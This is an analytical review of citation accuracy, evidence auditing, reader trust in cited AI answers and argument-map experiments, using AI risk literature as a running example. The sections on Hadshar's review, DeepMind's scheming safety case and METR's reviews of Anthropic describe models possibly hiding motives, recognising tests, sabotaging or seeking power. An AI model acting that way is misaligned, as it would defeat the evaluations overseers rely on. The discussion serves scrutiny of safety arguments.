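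The error rate varies widely between studies, and Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study could easily find anything from 5% to 46%. They found no improvement since the 1980s, although their headline rate is lower than the 25.4% that Jergas and Baethge (2015) reported in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*. The older figure was too high because some of the studies behind it divided the number of errors by the number of references in each paper's list, but authors cite the average reference about one and a half times. Correcting for this lowers the rate for the original 28 studies to 17.0%, almost the same as the new figure.

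LongtermWiki's error rate looks worse than medicine's, whether or not minor errors are counted, unless its checker was much stricter than the medical researchers. With minor errors included, the rate is 41% for the wiki and 16.9% for medicine. Without them, it is 15% for the wiki and 8% for medicine. The wiki's 15% isn't comparable to medicine's 16.9%, because only the medical figure includes minor errors.

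An overall error rate treats each citation separately, so it doesn't show how errors spread from one paper to the next. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced one belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, through 242 papers and the 675 citations between them. The belief was that patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein found in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the muscles. Authors cited papers that supported the belief more than papers that weakened it (citation bias). Papers with no data of their own repeated the belief and then became sources for further papers (amplification). Some authors cited a hypothesis as if it were a fact (invention). The same distortions appeared in applications for research funding.

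Many of those citations would pass an ordinary check, because the cited paper did state the belief. An auditor has to follow the chain until it reaches data or stops, as Gwern did with the story of the tank-spotting network. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces two familiar claims this way: that irrigated land grows 40% of the world's food, and that irrigation takes 70% of the fresh water people use. For the food figure, 40% of the citation paths ended in a document that didn't contain the claim, and another 40% ended in one that stated it without data or a source. For the water figure, both shares were 30%. At least six documents cite a 2014 United Nations report for the food figure, but the report doesn't contain it.

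Citation bias is a particular worry in research on dangers. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* reports that papers that found harm from bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, were 1.5 times more likely to be cited than papers that found none. People who write about AI risk could easily favour alarming experiments in the same way, and sceptics could favour failed predictions of doom. Checking their citations one at a time wouldn't reveal this bias, since every citation could be accurate.

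### Reviews of the AI risk literature

In 2023, Hadshar reviewed the claims behind AI risk one by one and graded the experiments separately from the arguments. The strongest experimental evidence she found was on badly specified goals, or "specification gaming". One database she used had more than 70 examples. Most came from games and simulations, but a few systems had done harm in real use. One healthcare program from 2019 had learned to predict what patients would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. Less money is spent on Black patients' care because they have less access to it, so the program rated them healthier than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses.

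Other claims had less evidence. Every example Hadshar found of a system learning the wrong goal came from a demonstration, and researchers could not tell whether the system had a goal or only behaved as if it did. Mathematical proofs showed that gaining power is the best strategy for most goals in certain idealised settings, but the only experiments on power-seeking were toy ones. Language models sometimes produced statements about wanting power, but these may have been imitations of text in their training data. Hadshar called the overall evidence "concerning but inconclusive".

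Most of the arguments and proofs in Hadshar's review are as strong as when she wrote it, but the experimental half is out of date. Laboratory evidence of deception has built up since, and there are now real incidents to study. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) presents a reproduction of a 2026 hacking incident involving AI agents. In a review that March, METR (2026) noted some low-severity misbehaviour by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that the company's own alignment tests had missed. Hadshar's question about the early demonstrations also applies to these cases, because seeing what an agent did doesn't settle whether it had a goal of its own.

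Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) were much more critical. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 and narrowed 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. At least two of them read each paper. They found many bold claims with little support. A considerable share of the papers defined dangerous AI by mental states such as consciousness, without showing how a machine could acquire them. Calculations of the timing or probability of a catastrophe were common and, in their view, far too precise. Hardly any papers discussed the chips, data centres and investment that AI development depends on. They concluded that the risks are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise.

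These complaints are reasonable for some of the papers, but they don't much weaken the argument as Carlsmith and Hadshar present it, which requires systems that make plans and understand their situation but doesn't require consciousness. Bareis and colleagues also kept only papers mainly about existential risk, so an experiment on unintended goals would not have counted as support if it never mentioned extinction. Their databases leave out blogs, books and commentaries, which they acknowledge dominate the debate. They also didn't count how many claims lacked support, so there is no error rate to compare with medicine's.

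Their paper has errors of its own. It makes a harmless mistake in calling the Go program AlphaGo "Aleph Alpha", the name of a German AI company. It also says that ties between the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and the US vice-president, JD Vance, helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy, but Andreessen is known for arguing that fears of existential risk are unfounded. This mistake matters more because part of the paper's case is that talk of runaway AI serves the interests of people who build and fund the technology.

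Hadshar interviewed no sceptics of AI risk, and Bareis and colleagues are impatient with people who believe in it. A review written jointly by sceptics and believers would be more convincing than either work.

### Starting from the conclusion

An auditor can also start with an argument's main conclusions and work back to the evidence. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency did this in 2010 with a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, after critics found mistakes in it. The report said that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, a poorly supported date taken from a campaign group. It also said that 55% of the Netherlands lies below sea level, using faulty wording that the Dutch agency itself had supplied. The correct figure is 26%, and another 29% is prone to river flooding.

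The auditors traced 32 conclusions about regional impacts from the report's summaries back through the chapters to their sources. In doing so they found further mistakes, including a forecast of falling productivity in African anchovy fisheries that came from misreading a study. They found no significant errors in the 32 conclusions, but they criticized some for relying on unexplained expert judgment and the summaries for concentrating on harmful effects.

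In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The most likely cause was fuel reaching a very hot air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had included this hazard, but that the engineers had rated it far too low. Many people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. The independent adviser approved the work without checking it properly.

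AI companies have begun to publish documents like safety cases, and outsiders have begun to review them. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six people each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind said that a model would need both a basic awareness of its situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human to do this, and that its tests showed Gemini fell short.

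DeepMind cited two papers as evidence of expert consensus that awareness was necessary. The reviewers concluded that the papers supported, at most, the weaker claim that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. The case for stealth depended on the premise that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled its evidence for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short comparison with human employees.

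They also offered two counterexamples to that premise. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. The Knight Capital loss doesn't fit their own definition of severe harm, which requires losses above $1 billion or a large number of deaths or casualties. Both incidents were also accidents, so they show that a single bad change can do enormous damage, but they are weaker evidence that somebody could do it on purpose without being noticed.

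### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades an argument claim by claim. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low, though not negligible, risk of "sabotage", meaning harmful actions a model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. It went through nine ways this could happen and relied throughout on three general claims:

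1. Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks.
2. It cannot reliably hide its reasoning when it takes on complex tasks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

METR assessed 16 claims. It agreed with 14 and "mostly" agreed with Claims 2 and 3. An earlier draft of its review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones. The published version listed nine minor and three significant, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response to the draft.

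The first significant issue was that Claim 2 covers only complex tasks, but Anthropic also used it to argue that the model could not be concealing bad motives. METR thought that concealing a motive might be simple, in which case Claim 2 doesn't apply. This led to the second issue, because Claim 3 relied heavily on tests of the model's behaviour, which are less informative if the model can tell that it is being tested. METR thought that recognising a test might also be simple, so Claim 2 could not rule it out. The same gap therefore weakened two of the three main claims. The third issue was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of the actions required for two of the nine routes to sabotage.

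METR became slightly less confident that the risk was low, but still thought so because Opus 4 had limited abilities and because of experience with earlier models. The conclusion therefore depended heavily on Claim 1. A reader could not have learned this from Anthropic's report, and METR wrote that the report should make clearer which evidence the conclusion depended on. Anthropic replied that it largely agreed with METR's review and with a second review by Anthropic staff, though it did not endorse every concern.

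METR could also check things that the public could not. It sent Anthropic a list of assumptions it expected the argument to depend on and asked the company to confirm them. Anthropic first answered that one potential problem with the model's training was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the problem might not be negligible, and revised parts of the report. Checking the published citations would not have uncovered this evidence.

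METR's later *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was more critical. It examined Anthropic's argument, in its February 2026 risk report, that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. The main evidence was a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The review points out that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could therefore have chosen "Unlikely" while thinking the chance was 40%.

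Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but five had given a higher answer before Anthropic followed up with them. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no.

METR called the evidence in the report inadequate but agreed with the conclusion. It did so partly because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and partly because, after months of public use, no one had credibly reported that the model had automated a risky field of research. METR had relied on similar evidence in its March review of the model's sabotage risk, where it found several subclaims weak but also accepted the overall conclusion.

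In all three reviews, METR found faults in the argument but accepted the conclusion. This is partly reassuring, because it suggests that the conclusions had more than one source of support. However, months of uneventful public use cannot help a company decide whether to release a model, and models' limited ability will be a weaker reason for confidence with each new generation. There may also be a selection effect, because Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review of the automation section. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and METR wants to end the arrangement, but under such a rule the public might never see the most damaging reviews.

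### How many claims to check

Few readers can spend months on one argument. Most will check a handful of claims, perhaps chosen at random, and hope that these are typical. If a share p of the claims in a long report are bad, the chance of finding at least one in n random checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 15% of citations don't support the claims they are cited for, an auditor who checks ten at random will find at least one of these about 80% of the time, since 0.85¹⁰ is about 0.20. Reaching 95% takes 19 checks. If only 5% of citations are bad, ten checks will find one about 40% of the time.

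Finding no errors in ten checked claims is weaker evidence of a report's quality than it seems. A report in which a quarter of the claims were bad would still pass all ten checks about 6% of the time. A reader can use ten clean checks to rule out a terrible report, but not to tell a good one from a mediocre one.

Random checks also treat every claim as equally important. Suppose a report has 200 claims, of which 30 are bad, and its conclusion depends on only five of the 200. Ten random checks will find one or two bad claims on average, most likely about something minor. There is only a 23% chance that the ten will include any of the five claims the conclusion depends on. If exactly one of those five is bad, the chance of checking it is 5%, so the reader will probably find a few small mistakes without learning that the conclusion has failed.

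It is better to check all five claims the argument depends on first, then use the other five checks on claims picked at random. The random checks still give some idea of how careful the author was. The first five are difficult to identify because authors seldom say which claims their argument depends on, as METR found with Anthropic, and readers may guess wrong.

Checking the stated claims will also miss unstated premises, which were common in the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues studied. A reader can't find these premises by sampling the text at random and has to reconstruct the argument instead.

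## Whether readers open sources and how citations affect trust

Readers usually have to open sources to check the claims an argument depends on, and most rarely do. An evidence index can change a reader's view directly only if the reader looks something up in it. It might still help other readers if a few people's checks lead the author to fix mistakes. It might also do harm if readers trust a text more because it cites sources they never open.

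### Clicks on Wikipedia's references

For *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020), Piccardi, Redi and colleagues added code to the English-language site that logged every click on a link in an article's reference section. The code also logged every time a reader held the mouse over a footnote number for more than a second, which brings up a small box describing the source. To turn these counts into rates, the team recorded page views from a third of reading sessions. The main figures cover four weeks in March and April 2019.

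Wikipedia readers clicked on a reference in 0.29% of page views. The rate was 0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on mobile devices. Of the roughly 24 million different web addresses linked in the articles' references, 93% got no clicks in the four weeks studied. Readers held the mouse over a footnote more often, in 1.4% of page views. The box that appears can show that a claim comes from a newspaper and not a journal, but not whether the newspaper supports the claim.

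Piccardi and colleagues matched short articles with long ones of similar topic and popularity, and found that readers clicked on references more often in the short ones (0.68% versus 0.27%). Short articles might attract a different sort of reader, so the team also looked at articles that had grown between October 2018 and April 2019. Readers clicked less on the longer version of the same article. They also clicked less on high-quality articles than on poor ones of about the same length, probably because people go to the references when the article hasn't told them what they wanted to know. Readers clicked especially often on sources about births, deaths, marriages and recent events, and on science pages they preferred sources that were free to read.

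Many of these clicks were probably not attempts to check a claim. Someone who opens an actor's obituary is more likely to be curious about the actor than suspicious of Wikipedia. The 0.29% figure is therefore probably too high as an estimate of how often ordinary readers check a claim against its source. The logs also don't show why people clicked or why others didn't. Those who didn't click may have trusted the article, already known the fact, or not cared.

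### Clicks on sources in AI answers

More recent figures cover Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above many search results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to let the Pew Research Center track them. About 18% of their searches produced an Overview, and they clicked on one of its sources in about 1% of visits to those pages. The study counted only clicks on the first three sources. It also collected the search pages in April, when some Overviews may have cited different sources. The true rate could be a little higher, but it is surely still low.

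People also clicked on ordinary search results less often when there was an Overview, in 8% of visits compared with 15%. That could be because Google tends to show Overviews for questions with quick answers. Chapekis and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for the length and form of the query, but an experiment is better evidence. The economics publication ProMarket describes one from early 2026, in which more than 1,000 people installed a browser extension that removed the Overviews for a random group of them. An Overview reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8%. So the summaries seem to make people open fewer pages, even though *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu and Iqbal, 2026) found that the cited pages fail to support 11% of the claims.

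People click only slightly more when they have a reason to check. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The highest click rate was about 12%, for ChatGPT. The students were mostly satisfied with the answers, including those from chatbots with poor references. Twelve students are too few for a precise estimate, but they mostly judged accuracy without opening a source.

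Putting the evidence closer to the claim may help. ScholarQA, a tool that answers scientific questions, attaches a card to each citation with an excerpt from the paper. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, found that users opened these cards at a 27% higher rate on their fourth question than on their first. In a companion tool that lists relevant papers, clicks through to the papers fell by 24% over the same period, apparently because people learned enough from the list. A low click rate can therefore mean that readers found what they needed without clicking. An excerpt is quick to read, like the supporting quotation in a claim registry, but readers won't see what the rest of the paper says.

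### Trust in answers with citations

Logs don't record how a citation affects someone who never opens it. To study this, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, recruited 303 people online. Each participant asked a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing. The answers were at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some participants saw citations to web pages relevant to the answer, while others saw random pages taken from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

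The average rating was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Most of the increase came with the first citation, and the difference between one and five was not statistically significant.

Ding and colleagues say in their abstract that even random citations raised trust, but the evidence for this is weak. In their statistical model, having citations adds 0.39 points and having random ones subtracts 0.27. Random citations therefore score only about 0.13 points higher than none, and they report no direct test of whether this difference is real. Their analysis also treats some 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so all of these figures are less certain than they look.

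Much of the 0.27-point penalty for random citations may reflect chance differences between the two groups. The citations appeared as bare numbers, and participants could see the web address only by holding the mouse over one, which they did for just 9.8% of the answers with citations. The other answers looked the same whether their citations were relevant or random. For the checked answers alone to lower the average by 0.27, their ratings would have had to fall by nearly three points. They did not fall that far, as checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55.

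That 7.55 is about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations, so citations seem to lose their benefit when people look at irrelevant ones. But people checked only 193 answers, and they gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Checking may have reduced their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. Seeing an irrelevant source didn't make people trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

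In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) report a much larger experiment in which 4,927 US adults read AI Overviews on nine questions about public affairs. Adding reference links to the same text increased people's trust in it and their willingness to share it. Broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones, although participants could click on them. The increase in trust was larger among people without a college degree. The overall increase was significant for only three of the nine questions, including one about AI replacing jobs, and not for questions on gun control, vaccines or climate change.

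Li and Aral also found that highlighting passages to show the AI's confidence in them lowered trust, even when it marked both high-confidence and low-confidence passages. If status labels in a claim registry, such as "provisional", have the same effect, an author who honestly labels uncertain claims could be trusted less than one who labels nothing.

Both experiments were artificial, since people rated short answers in one sitting with nothing at stake. They might read a long argument about AI risk quite differently. The ratings also don't show whether the trust was deserved. A citation that raises trust in a correct answer does no harm, but people also gave more trust to answers with broken links, which are no reason for it.

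### Stating sources and reasoning in full

Laying out sources and reasoning might make an argument less persuasive by giving critics more to attack, or more persuasive by making the author seem honest and well informed. O'Keefe's *Justification explicitness and persuasive effect* combined earlier experiments that compared more and less explicit versions of a message. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises its results and those of O'Keefe's later analysis of messages that mention opposing arguments.

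| Change to the message | Studies | Correlation with persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the sources of information | 13 | 0.07 |
| Spelling out the supporting argument | 18 | 0.14 |
| Answering opposing arguments instead of ignoring them | 42 | 0.08 |
| Mentioning opposing arguments without answering them | 65 | −0.05 |

These effects are small. Suppose two equal groups read different versions of a message, and half of all the readers end up agreeing with it. A correlation of 0.07 would mean that 53.5% of those who saw the sources agree, against 46.5% of those who didn't. With a correlation of 0.14, the split would be 57% to 43%. So authors don't usually lose support by being explicit, and spelling out the reasoning may help more than naming sources, though the two correlations come from different sets of experiments.

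The result in the last row of the table is a problem for evidence indexes, which are supposed to list sources that contradict a claim. An author who lists these sources without responding to them will probably persuade slightly fewer people, and so has a motive to leave them out.

The sources in these experiments were mostly reputable. *Argumentation Explicitness And Persuasive Effect* (1998) suggests two ways naming them could work. People may judge the source's quality, so that a bad source should backfire, or they may take any source as a sign that the argument is sound, so that even a bad one would help. Two older experiments with weak sources gave opposite results. Li and Aral's results with broken links favour the second explanation, at least for short AI answers.

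People can tell good arguments from bad ones when they pay attention. In many experiments, strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones by a wider margin when the topic affected the audience personally or something else made them think harder. This suggests that readers often lack the motivation to check an argument more than they lack the ability.

### Relying on a few checkers

Perhaps most readers don't need to check sources, because a few careful readers will do it for them. If one person finds a mistake and the author corrects it, all later readers benefit. Authors who expect to be checked may also take more care. It would then be reasonable for readers to trust a text more if it has citations, even if they open none of them, because a false claim is easier to expose when it comes with a source.

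Outside checks sometimes lead to corrections. Anthropic revised its 2025 report on sabotage in response to questions from METR. Critics also caught the IPCC's false date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers, though only after publication.

Wikipedia's low click rate also weakens this argument less than it seems to. Readers still click references more than 14 million times a month, according to *Navigating Knowledge* (2025). Piccardi and colleagues also left out anyone who was logged in or had edited a page, the people most likely to check a source and fix the article.

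Casual readers alone would protect only popular pages. Suppose an article has ten references, one of which doesn't support its claim, and that clicks are spread evenly among them. A reader would then open the bad one in about 0.029% of page views. If one in ten of the people who open it notices the problem and reports it, the chance of at least one report in N views is

1 − (1 − 0.00029 × 0.1)ᴺ

The chance that anyone reports a particular bad citation is about 94% for a Wikipedia article with 100,000 views, 25% for one with 10,000 and less than 1% for one with 300. Roughly 83% of the articles that people viewed had fewer than 300 views a month. For a report on AI risk with 200 references and 5,000 readers, the chance is also below 1% at Wikipedia's click rate, and it would be only about 7% if readers clicked ten times as often. These estimates assume that one in ten readers who open the source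 report the problem. That rate is a guess, and it is probably too high for mistakes in reasoning, which a reader can miss even with the source open.

A reviewer who sets out to test the main claims is therefore far more useful than thousands of casual readers. But corrections don't always spread. The story of the tank-spotting network, for example, circulated for decades. In medicine, decades of audits have not clearly reduced the rate of wrong citations. This is some evidence against the idea that authors are more careful when they expect a check, but most medical authors probably never expected one. A journal could test the idea by telling a random half of its authors that someone will check five of their citations before publication, then comparing the two groups' error rates.

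Relying on other people's checks works least well for chatbots, which write a new answer for each user. When one user finds a bad citation, that doesn't protect the next, who will get different text and perhaps different sources. Forethought's proposed public databases of checked citations would partly solve this.

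## Experiments with readers of argument maps

Readers seldom open sources, but a finished argument map shows them the structure of an argument without their having to click anything. Very few researchers have tested whether seeing that structure changes anyone's opinion. The most direct test is a pilot experiment about the proposed wall along the US border with Mexico, which Cullen and Sharma describe in *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*.

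### The border-wall pilot

Cullen and Sharma compare following an argument in prose to playing chess in one's head. Most readers can't keep every part of the argument in mind, so they judge a simplified version they make up as they read, and their existing opinions influence what goes into it. With a map, readers have less to remember and piece together themselves, which should reduce bias.

People's opinions affect how they judge arguments. In *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) gave 840 UK adults the same arguments about immigration, and people on each side rated the arguments they agreed with as stronger. In an experiment covered in PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, agreement with an argument affected people's ratings about three times as much as its quality did. Some of this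 effect is reasonable, since someone with good reason to think a premise is false should rate the argument lower.

Cullen and Sharma recruited North Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They knew from earlier studies that people on the site leaned liberal, so they chose an argument for building the wall, adapted from a magazine essay. Participants first answered four questions on seven-point scales: how much they supported the wall, how morally bad the people on the other side were, how confident they were in their own view, and how happy the idea of the wall made them. They also took a short test of whether they question answers that seem obvious but are wrong.

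Each participant then read the argument as prose or as a map, assigned at random. Both versions contained the same claims, but the map used colour, lines and shapes to show which claims supported which. Participants' bonus pay depended on a quiz about the argument, to encourage careful reading. Afterwards they answered the four questions again and rated how intelligent the argument was.

Among people who read the prose, supporters of the wall thought the argument more intelligent than opponents did, but prior attitude did not predict the rating among people who read the map. Cullen and Sharma tested whether the effect of prior attitude depended on the format and got F(1,184) = 11.5, which chance alone would produce about once in a thousand experiments. Opponents who read the map rated the argument 0.63 standard deviations higher than opponents who read the prose, which means that an opponent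 from the map group would give the higher rating about two times in three. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from 0.20 to 1.1, so the true effect could be modest or very large.

Opinions about the wall itself moved much less. Opponents who read the map became 0.28 points more supportive on the seven-point scale, compared with 0.06 points for those who read the prose, and the interval for the difference reaches zero. The published statistics imply that about 45 opponents read each version, so the net shift towards supporting the wall totalled about 13 points in the map group and about three in the prose group. Most people who came to think more highly of the argument apparently kept their opinion of the wall.

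### Jumbled boxes

To test whether diagrams just look clever, Cullen and Sharma moved the claims in the map around without regard to their logic, which left a diagram that resembled the original but contained no argument. Opponents of the wall gave it an average intelligence rating of 3.6 and supporters gave it 4.8, so the gap between the two sides returned. Neither the ratings nor any other outcome differed significantly from the results for the prose.

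This makes it unlikely that boxes and colours alone impressed people. It is weaker evidence that readers of the real map followed its logic. Cullen and Sharma compare the jumbled map with the prose but report no direct test of the jumbled map against the real one. They also seem to have added the jumbled version later, in which case they did not randomly assign readers to the two maps. And a scrambled diagram is confusing, so annoyance at its content might have roughly cancelled out any good impression its looks made.

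The comparison with prose also casts some doubt on the rating. Participants judged a coherent argument in prose to be about as intelligent as a set of disconnected claims. Prose readers may extract almost none of the structure, as the theory would suggest, or participants may have rated the individual claims and paid little attention to how they connected.

### How far to trust the pilot

With about 45 opponents in each group, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a change in support as large as the one it reported. When experiments this small find an effect, their estimates of its size tend to be too large.

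Cullen and Sharma also looked at many outcomes. They analysed each of the four questions twice, once using the final answer and once using the change, and they checked whether the format's effect depended on prior polarization, on the reasoning test, or on both together. That makes about 32 tests of the format, of which one or two would reach the usual 5% threshold by chance. For example, opponents with low scores on the reasoning test thought supporters of the wall less morally evil if they had read the map, but the p-value was 0.03 and the comparison involved perhaps 40 people. The result on intelligence ratings is much stronger and would remain significant after a correction for nine or ten outcomes. However, that rating is not among the four questions listed in the procedure, and the report gives no indication that Cullen and Sharma had named it in advance as their main outcome.

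The paper also reports no quiz scores. If the theory is right, the map should have helped people understand the argument, and the scores were the obvious way to check whether it did.

A bigger limitation is that everyone read one argument on one topic. A higher rating is an improvement only if the argument deserves it. To find out whether maps make people better judges, an experiment would need to test a good and a bad version of the same argument and check whether the map raised ratings of the good one and lowered ratings of the bad one. The jumbled map can't be used as the bad version because it contains no argument, whereas bad arguments in practice usually have a clear structure and a false or missing premise.

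According to the report, replications would come next, but none seems to have been published. Cullen's publications on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, include the pilot but no follow-up. Nick Byrd, a cognitive scientist who worked with Cullen at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a talk in 2020 on "depolarizing" immigration policy with argument maps. His CV, which runs into 2026, gives no results and still lists a paper with Cullen and Daniel Oppenheimer on "attempting" this as in preparation. A large and reliable effect would probably have appeared in print by now, though researchers leave papers unfinished for many reasons. Cullen has since worked on conversation instead. In *Philosophers Develop AI-Based Teaching Tool to Promote Constructive Disagreement*, Cullen and DiBella present an AI chat platform that helps students argue about contentious subjects.

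The pilot is therefore a reason to run a proper experiment, but not a good basis for expecting a map of the AI risk debate to change readers' views.

### What students remember

The evidence on memory is better. Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2013), in *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory*, ran three experiments with first-year students in Galway. For the first, they took 30 claims from Robert Horn's huge map of the debate over whether computers can think. They gave 131 students ten minutes to study these claims as text or as a map, either in a lecture hall or alone in a booth. The students then had to fill in the reasons for and objections to particular claims.

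Students who had studied the map remembered more than those who had studied the text. In the lecture hall they averaged 7.97 out of 28, compared with 5.80 for the text group, and the advantage was similar in the booths. But the map did not help with comprehension. Students had to say whether each of 12 of the claims supported or opposed the idea that computers can think, and guessing would give an average score of six. The four groups averaged between 6.5 and 7.5, and the map groups scored slightly but not significantly lower than the text groups.

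That is a poor result, given that the map marked objections in a different colour from reasons. It may reflect the test more than the maps, since nearly everyone scored close to chance, which left little room for a difference to appear. The students also knew a test was coming, and may have memorised claims without thinking about their role in the argument. Dwyer and colleagues suggest that the students, who had only had an introductory lecture on maps, needed more practice with them. Most people who come across a map of AI risk will have had less training than these students.

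The second experiment used a different topic, whether aggression has biological causes, and two lengths of argument. The 286 students had 15 minutes to study and took a test straight away, and 199 of them came back a week later to take it again. These are the average scores out of 24:

| Length of argument | Time of test | Text | Map | Advantage of map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 claims | Straight away | 7.76 | 10.83 | 3.07 |
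| 30 claims | A week later | 6.28 | 7.58 | 1.30 |
| 50 claims | Straight away | 5.26 | 6.47 | 1.21 |
| 50 claims | A week later | 3.94 | 4.05 | 0.11 |

The map had a clear advantage over the text on the day of the study session, but a week later the overall difference was no longer significant. Nearly half of the students who had studied the larger map did not return, so the last row is especially uncertain.

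Argument length affected students' memory more than format did. Students who read 30 claims as plain text remembered more than students who read 50 claims as a map. Dwyer and colleagues had expected maps to help most with longer arguments, where readers have more to keep track of. On average, maps helped more with the shorter argument, as in an earlier study by the same team, but in this experiment the difference in benefit between the two lengths was not statistically significant.

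### Maps and outlines

An outline that indents reasons under the claims they support shows much of the same structure as a map and needs no special software. In the third experiment, 136 students read a text about the right to bear arms. Some then filled in 12 blanks in a map of the text, others filled in 12 blanks in an outline of it, and the rest wrote summaries. Average recall was 9.42 out of 24 in the map group, 7.76 in the outline group and 4.84 in the summary group.

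Dwyer and colleagues found that the map and the outline both beat the summary, with no significant difference between the two. They conclude that the hierarchy probably matters more than the way it is drawn. However, a simple test comparing the two on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.03, without their adjustment for students' verbal and spatial ability or any correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a map is somewhat better than an outline.

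The summary was also a weak comparison, because students in the other two groups received a structure with most of the claims already in place, while the summary group started with a blank page. Dwyer and colleagues also excluded students who had completed less than a third of their exercise, which could have skewed the results if one exercise discouraged more of the weaker students than another.

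Cullen and Sharma did not test an outline, so even if their result on intelligence ratings is real, indented bullet points might have produced it too.

### Summaries of an online debate

A debate summary is simpler than an argument map because it lists the main points on each side without showing how they connect. In *Towards Healthy Engagement with Online Debates*, Rieger, Shaheen and colleagues (2022) tested whether such summaries help people take in arguments they disagree with. The team, led from Delft University of Technology, published its hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any data.

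The 212 participants had strong opinions on school uniforms, capital punishment or choosing a baby's sex. Each read a page of 18 short comments on one of these topics. The comments made three arguments for a proposal and three against. About a quarter of the participants saw only the comments. The others also saw a summary and a message encouraging them to read it. The message was either neutral or persuasive, and the persuasive messages were either matched to the participant's personality or chosen at random. The participants then said whether each of ten arguments had come up in the debate.

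The summaries had no detectable effect on how well people recognised opposing arguments (F(3,208) = 0.65, p = 0.59). Participants also showed little bias for the summaries to correct. They answered correctly for 68% of the arguments on their own side and 64% of those on the other, a difference that was not significant.

Rieger and colleagues wonder whether the task was too easy. The comments were unusually well written, there was no time limit, and the participants were keen enough that 81% added a comment of their own. But the test made it hard to identify arguments that hadn't appeared. People correctly recognised 82.5% of the arguments they had seen but correctly rejected only 42.6% of those they hadn't, so many of them were probably answering "yes" to anything plausible. The experiment was only large enough to detect a moderate effect, so it could have missed a small benefit.

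Rieger and colleagues also measured opinions, though they had made no prediction about them. On a seven-point scale, people who saw a summary softened their original view by 0.9 to 1.1 points on average, compared with 0.6 for people who saw only the comments. Some softening was likely in every group, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. That tendency can't explain why the groups differed, but chance could. The researchers present the result only as an idea to test in a later study.

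If the effect is real, it may not be a good one. The summary gave three arguments for each side regardless of their merits, and Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that such a format hides how strong each side's case is. Readers might become more moderate because the page looks balanced. A map of the AI risk debate with equal numbers of green and red boxes could make both believers and sceptics more moderate, even if one side's arguments were much better.

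### What the field measures

Many studies have examined argument maps, but almost none measured belief. *Charting the field* (2025), a review in *Frontiers in Education*, sorts 45 studies of argument maps and similar tools in higher education by what they measured.

| Main outcome | Studies |
|---|---|
| Test scores or grades | 15 |
| Argument maps the students produced | 9 |
| Essays | 7 |
| A mixture, such as tests, surveys and interviews | 14 |

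None of these categories covers changes of opinion about the map's subject. A survey in one of the mixed studies may have asked about this, but it was not a main outcome in any study. By contrast, 22 of the 45 studies collected people's views of the software or the method. Leaving opinion change out of the main outcomes makes sense for research on teaching, where the aim is to help students reason and write rather than to change their politics.

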